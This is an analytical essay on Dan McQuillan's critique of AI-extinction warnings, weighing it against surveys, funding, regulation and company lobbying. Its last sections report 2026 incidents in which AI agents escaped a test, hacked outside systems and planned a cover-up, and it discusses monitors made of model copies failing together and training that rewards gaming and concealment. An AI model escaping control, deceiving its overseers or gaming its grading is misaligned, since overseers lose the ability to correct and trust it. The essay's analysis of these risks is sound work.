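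Bristow and colleagues trace both sets of problems to competition between companies, weak accountability, and the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. The two camps also support many of the same remedies, including regulation and assessments of a system's likely effects before its release. Häggström, borrowing an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had learned to trick it into giving recipes for methamphetamine and producing racist slurs. Someone worried about racism and someone worried about AI takeover could both object that OpenAI didn't know how to control its product.

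The example works because the harm came from a failure of control, which is not true of many of McQuillan's examples. Officials in Rotterdam wanted a machine to pick out welfare recipients for investigation, and it did. Better control over AI would make such a machine do what officials want more reliably, which would not help the people it picked out. McQuillan has come close to making this point, since he rejects audits for bias on similar grounds. An alliance between the two camps could still win inspection rights or liability laws that would help both, but it would not stop a public office from doing harm on purpose.

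Häggström wants people concerned with ethics and safety to unite against accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who oppose most limits on AI. Other alliances are possible. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, teamed up with Melanie Mitchell, a critic of existential-risk talk, against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Émile Torres expects safety advocates to join the accelerationists once they think they can control superintelligence. Häggström rejects this prediction but concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories give "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. Torres's suspicion would matter to McQuillan, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, because many safety advocates hope to build it eventually.

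### Longtermism and eugenics

McQuillan relies on Torres's essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) to link longtermism to the ranking of people. The essay doesn't use the word "eugenics". Torres makes two other charges, both of which suit McQuillan's purpose better than the history of IQ does.

Like Bostrom, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill multiplied the number of future lives by a reduction in extinction risk. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, they valued a cut of a millionth of a percentage point at a million lives. Torres imagines them choosing between a button that would save a million living people and one that would make that tiny cut in risk. On their theory, the two are equally good, so they would have to flip a coin. Torres fears that a political leader who believed this could use it to excuse atrocities.

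The second charge concerns the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country seemed "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres connects this argument with white supremacy.

Balwit (2021), then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, answered Torres in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*. Her main complaint is selective quotation. For example, Torres quotes Bostrom as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four" but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what follows from a theory he does not hold. Torres replied that the criticism was of the theory, whoever held it.

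Balwit writes that Beckstead's passage is three sentences out of 198 pages, and that it concerns the knock-on effects of saving someone, since he thinks all lives have equal intrinsic worth. She adds that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a student. Balwit grants that transhumanism, the hope of improving human bodies and minds through technology, has connections with eugenics. But she argues that doctors have run trials on prisoners of war, and nobody thinks this discredits modern medicine.

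Her comparison with medicine answers an argument from ancestry well. Her defence of Beckstead's passage is weaker, because even if all lives have equal worth, his calculation still gives a richer country's citizen priority on grounds of productivity. This is close to the sorting by economic usefulness that McQuillan sees in welfare systems, though it isn't eugenics, which is about who should have children. He could have made that comparison without mentioning IQ. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) offers another way to criticise what longtermists believe now. She objects that longtermism, like EA, blocks struggles for political change by suggesting that existing economic tools can solve every problem.

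Longtermists also disagree about how widely these criticisms apply. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, another reply from within EA, concedes that many criticisms of Bostrom are correct but argues that they don't apply to later work, above all Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Balwit calls transhumanism a fringe view among longtermists. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk, treats transhumanism as one of three pillars of the field's original and most influential approach. The other two are strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. Both could be right, since a field's founding ideas can remain influential even when few people in it still hold them.

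Torres has since extended the charge of eugenics to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres argues that they would still want a controllable superintelligence one day, and that their utopia would almost certainly mean the end of the human species. This is at least an argument about what they want now. Bristow and colleagues suggest how a reader might accept Torres's argument and still worry about AI. They borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the various conceptions people have of it, which would let a reader reject a utopian conception of AI safety but keep the concept.

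Häggström accuses Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru of "grievance archaeology". He also accuses them of quoting Hinton's warning about digital intelligence without its last 14 words, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention.

### The dispute on the left

McQuillan's view of AI's abilities was common on the left, and in 2026 other left-wing writers began to attack it. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing publications had settled on the idea that a language model is a kind of autocomplete. He quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* as examples. He thought the idea was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were "more toy than tool", but had since become an excuse for ignoring a technology that could affect billions of people. He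 named Senator Bernie Sanders as an exception.

Quotations from four magazines don't amount to a survey, and some left-wing writers had already taken other positions. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* introduced an article arguing that the real divide is between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* criticised debunkers who treat AI as pure hype. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* was closer to McQuillan's position, arguing that employers use exaggerated claims about AI to force workers into worse jobs.

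After the incidents of summer 2026, *The Nation*, one of the magazines Kagan-Kans had quoted, published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, on 14 September. Futrelle writes that in the OpenAI attack, some 1,200 agents escaped a test, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. Futrelle compares the reports to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. He wants people to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively.

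Three days later, Leigh Phillips argued against the charge of "criti-hype" in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people who sell it. The British socialist Richard Seymour had just called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Nathan Robinson, whose magazine had published Torres's essay, asked how AI could kill everyone. Phillips grants that earlier panics, such as the millennium bug and the fear of "grey goo" from nanotechnology, came to nothing. But he writes that the wolves in the story of the boy who cried wolf are real, and that false alarms are dangerous because people stop listening.

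The fable is a good answer to Seymour, because past false alarms cannot show that the next one is false. It doesn't answer Robinson, who asked for a mechanism. Häggström offers part of one when he points out that an AI without robots could still act through people it had deceived or persuaded. The hacking also shows that agents can coordinate against instructions, though that is far from killing anyone.

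McQuillan could concede all of this and keep much of his case. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues from the left that the main trouble with AI is the political projects it serves, which would remain if all the hype disappeared. A critic who takes this view can grant that AI is as powerful as its makers believe. McQuillan's account of AI in benefits offices and at borders would fit this view well, but he would have to give up his claim that deep learning is not heading for anything that could threaten civilisation.

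Sanders has gone further than most safety advocates. In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligent AI. As Phillips describes it, the bill would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict new safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. A permanent ban would stop the companies from building the product they say they are racing to build, so this use of the extinction warning is hard to see as serving their interests.

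If McQuillan is right that superintelligence isn't coming, nothing would be lost by banning it, and the pause would still restrain companies he wants to restrain. His most likely objection, which he has not made, is that a law against a future machine would make everything below its threshold look acceptable. The software that scores benefit claimants is far below that threshold, and the bill as announced would leave it in use.

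## The disputed points and the evidence on them

### Public concern and official time

McQuillan's claim about attention is easier to test than his others, because researchers can show people warnings of extinction and then ask what worries them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that did this, each with different participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

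One group in each experiment read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

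The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
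|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly distinguishable from chance, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. That fall is the best support for McQuillan in the data, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

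Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people grew more concerned when they heard about lost jobs or damage to mental health. If talk of extinction is a smokescreen, it does not seem to work very well on the public.

Officials may respond differently, because a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between the two dangers, while someone filling in a survey can give both nine out of ten. The experiments also measured opinion just after people had read five headlines, which is a poor test of the effect of years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, a more careful claim than the paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review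 of research on treating AI as human, likewise takes the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open how institutions set agendas and spend money.

The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest case of officials devoting time to catastrophic risks. The programme in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four round tables on risk. One covered misuse in areas such as biology and hacking, another covered unpredictable leaps in ability, and a third covered loss of control. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality together.

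The UK government denied that it wanted to "minimise the wider societal risks". It thought existing bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and each country's government could deal with them better. This is a reasonable division of labour, since a system that escapes control can do damage across borders, which a city's benefits office usually can't. But it leaves people on benefits to rely on the governments that score them, and McQuillan would be unlikely to see that as protection.

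The guest list also favoured governments, companies and researchers. Most of the civil society groups in town for the summit gathered at the British Library because they had no invitation to Bletchley, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The law firm Allen & Overy mentions an open letter in which non-profits and trade unions complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, raised the same objection in a speech in London. She described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

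Fear of catastrophe shaped the Bletchley summit, which was an important meeting. But the summit was new and did not replace one on welfare algorithms, so it isn't evidence that this fear displaced a meeting on present harms. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But CSIS describes the order as sprawling and specific on only a few issues, including biosecurity, for which it set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. The range of topics in the order therefore makes its treatment of present harms look stronger than it was.

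Other evidence from 2023 counts weakly against crowding out. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the warnings of that spring than in the months before, and critics such as Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster. Interest in all AI topics was growing at the time, so these figures can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

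Grants are better evidence, because a foundation has to choose. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Per year, that is a change from

$570,000 ÷ 5 = $114,000

to

$1,330,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $443,000,

or nearly four times as much. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

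AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, still thinks the balance is wrong. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that longtermism and EA receive "outsized resources". Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in EA, had directed to AI safety. The figure comes from a 2023 overview on LessWrong, so it was already two years old, and they give no total for work on present harms to compare it with. AI safety probably does receive more, since grants to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League are much smaller. But this doesn't show that AI safety took money away from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's other large causes included global health, so without AI safety the money might have bought malaria nets rather than audits of welfare software.

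Loi and colleagues have better evidence about access to politicians. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They also argue that longtermist arithmetic will always rank present harms lower, but this applies only to funders who base their decisions on that arithmetic.

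A study of how regulators and legislatures divided their budgets, staff and hearings among different kinds of harm could settle more of this dispute than further surveys. It would compare the period before the spring of 2023 with the period after, and countries where extinction risk was widely discussed with countries where it was not. To test McQuillan's broader claim, researchers would also have to count how often officials considered not using AI at all.

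### What the companies gain

Anthropic shows that a company can warn of catastrophe and prosper. Its market value was $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). It raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes through a company that owns one special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), but Fortune reports that a trust whose members may not directly hold the stock elects most of the board.

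It is harder to show that the warnings helped produce this wealth. Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed such warnings. Investors may be buying shares because they believe AI will become extremely powerful, and a company can encourage that belief with or without talk of danger. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic of AI, takes a position close to this view on his site Cybernetic Forests, describing the share sale as "fueled by a 60-year-old promise of superintelligent machines".

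The warning and the promise can be hard to separate, though. On the day of the flotation, Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic could "drive at 200 miles an hour" but might choose 90 and use the difference to build its models properly. A worried listener hears restraint in this, while an investor also hears that Anthropic could move much faster.

If extinction talk serves the companies, it should lead to rules that demand little of them. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, fits this prediction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

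American states have gone further. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, with incident reports due within 72 hours. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

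These are binding duties, so extinction talk has not kept the companies free of regulation. Nor do the rules fit the theory that large firms want safety law in order to crush small rivals, because New York's applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But they are cheap to break. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and compared with Anthropic's market value that is

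$10⁶ ÷ $(1.75 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷.

For a person with savings of $100,000, the same proportion would be about six cents.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of their interests than what they signed. Anthropic endorsed California's bill in September 2025, when it was already publishing a framework of the kind the bill required. Its own proposals in 2026 were less favorable to state regulation. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears extinction from AI and often writes about Anthropic, discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had written. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft supports McQuillan's suspicion better than the share price does, since it shows a company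 that warns of catastrophe trying to replace state laws with rules it had written itself.

The AI industry was divided in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed state regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, though AI seemed to decide few races. If extinction talk were good for AI companies in general, Brockman's side would have had no reason to spend money against candidates who took it seriously. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that such talk helps a company that has made safety its brand.

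Testing the narrower version would require evidence of how each company lobbied in private on the clauses that would burden it most, such as liability, audits and limits on training. If a company warned of extinction but quietly had those clauses removed, that would prove McQuillan's point, even if the danger were real. It would be hard to accuse a company of cynicism if it supported the clauses as well as giving the warning.

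### Proofs and people

Later evidence has weakened McQuillan's June 2023 statement that nothing in the machinery "even borders on" intelligence more than it has the rest of his case. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. A version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, followed within a day.

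McQuillan's phrase "bullshit engines" does not fit a proof that passes Lean, which is correct however it was produced. He could reply that no machine understood the proof, and if intelligence requires a mind, no theorem will refute him. Training has also changed. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Salvaggio describes how engineers now give a model questions whose answers they can check, and reward the text that reliably leads to those answers. The model still predicts the next word, as McQuillan said, but on such questions its training rewards correct answers.

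McQuillan can still make a strong case that AI's success where answers can be checked, as in the mathematics of 2026, does not justify using it on people. The proof checker Lean applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a claimant deserves help or a prisoner will reoffend. In a welfare system, the "correct answers" are often the past decisions of investigators, who also chose whom to investigate, so a model that matches those decisions perfectly may only repeat the investigators' habits.

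However, the same distinction weakens his case against existential risk. Success at hacking is easy to check, because an attacker either gets into a system or does not. The same is true of much AI research, where a new training method either improves a score or does not. If models improve fastest where success is easy to check, some of the abilities that most worry safety researchers are likely to be among the fastest to improve, and a model could acquire them without being good at judging people.

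### Loss of control without a mind

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Anthropic's own models, so the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was not an isolated case. Nate Soares called the OpenAI incident a "warning shot" in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

McQuillan endorsed a different reading, which Salvaggio gave in August on the podcast *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan*. In an essay based on that appearance, Salvaggio argues that no machine went rogue, because there was no mind to rebel. He calls the agents a "stochastic flock", many copies of one model that repeat patterns their training has rewarded. In his view, OpenAI is at fault because its staff removed the safeguards, set the task and failed to watch what happened, and saying that the AI went rogue excuses them.

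Salvaggio is persuasive about blame, because a company that calls its product rogue makes a failure of supervision sound like an act of nature. McQuillan makes much the same complaint about governments and their algorithms. But Salvaggio's reading does little to make the behaviour less dangerous, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not there is a mind behind it, and he writes that it is "still worth worrying about". *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, places three of the summer's incidents on the institute's scale for loss of control according to what the models did to real systems without authorisation.

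In one respect the flock is worse than a crowd of separate minds. Suppose that ten independent reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault. The chance that all ten miss it is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. If the reviewers are copies with exactly the same blind spot, they all miss it together, and the chance is still one in ten. Salvaggio makes a similar point when he writes that running 1,000 agents can be a chance to make one mistake 1,000 times. A company that uses copies of a model to supervise one another gets much less protection than the number of copies suggests.

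The reading matters more for the extreme scenarios, because a takeover seems to need systems that pursue an aim over a long time and hide it from their makers, which a mere imitator might never do. But Salvaggio describes models that training has shaped to reach a reward. Paul Christiano described much the same mechanism in the Hinton Lectures, where he worried that training rewards high scores instead of real help and that models are learning to game the grading. If concealment earns a higher score, training can produce it whether or not there is any intent to deceive. Salvaggio and Christiano disagree mainly about how far this mechanism could go.

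METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has given one of the more careful assessments of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI aims or behaviour at odds with what the makers want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

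That judgement partly supports both sides. McQuillan was right that the systems available in the summer of 2026 were not about to end civilisation. But better models will remove the reason for this, and they were arriving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much fuller access to company data, again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but added that these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

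McQuillan could also object to how METR reached the October verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a report by Anthropic, and the company had the right to veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, much of the evidence about whether these systems are dangerous passes through the companies that sell them.

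Tests could narrow the disagreement over "rogue AI". If unauthorised behaviour disappears once engineers keep the safeguards on, set tasks that have solutions and monitor the agents properly, Salvaggio's explanation, negligence, will look nearly complete. If the behaviour continues in ordinary use, or if agents get better at hiding it from their monitors, negligence will explain less. Saxe, an expert quoted in Scientific American, thought that better planning could have limited the OpenAI breach, but also that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems.
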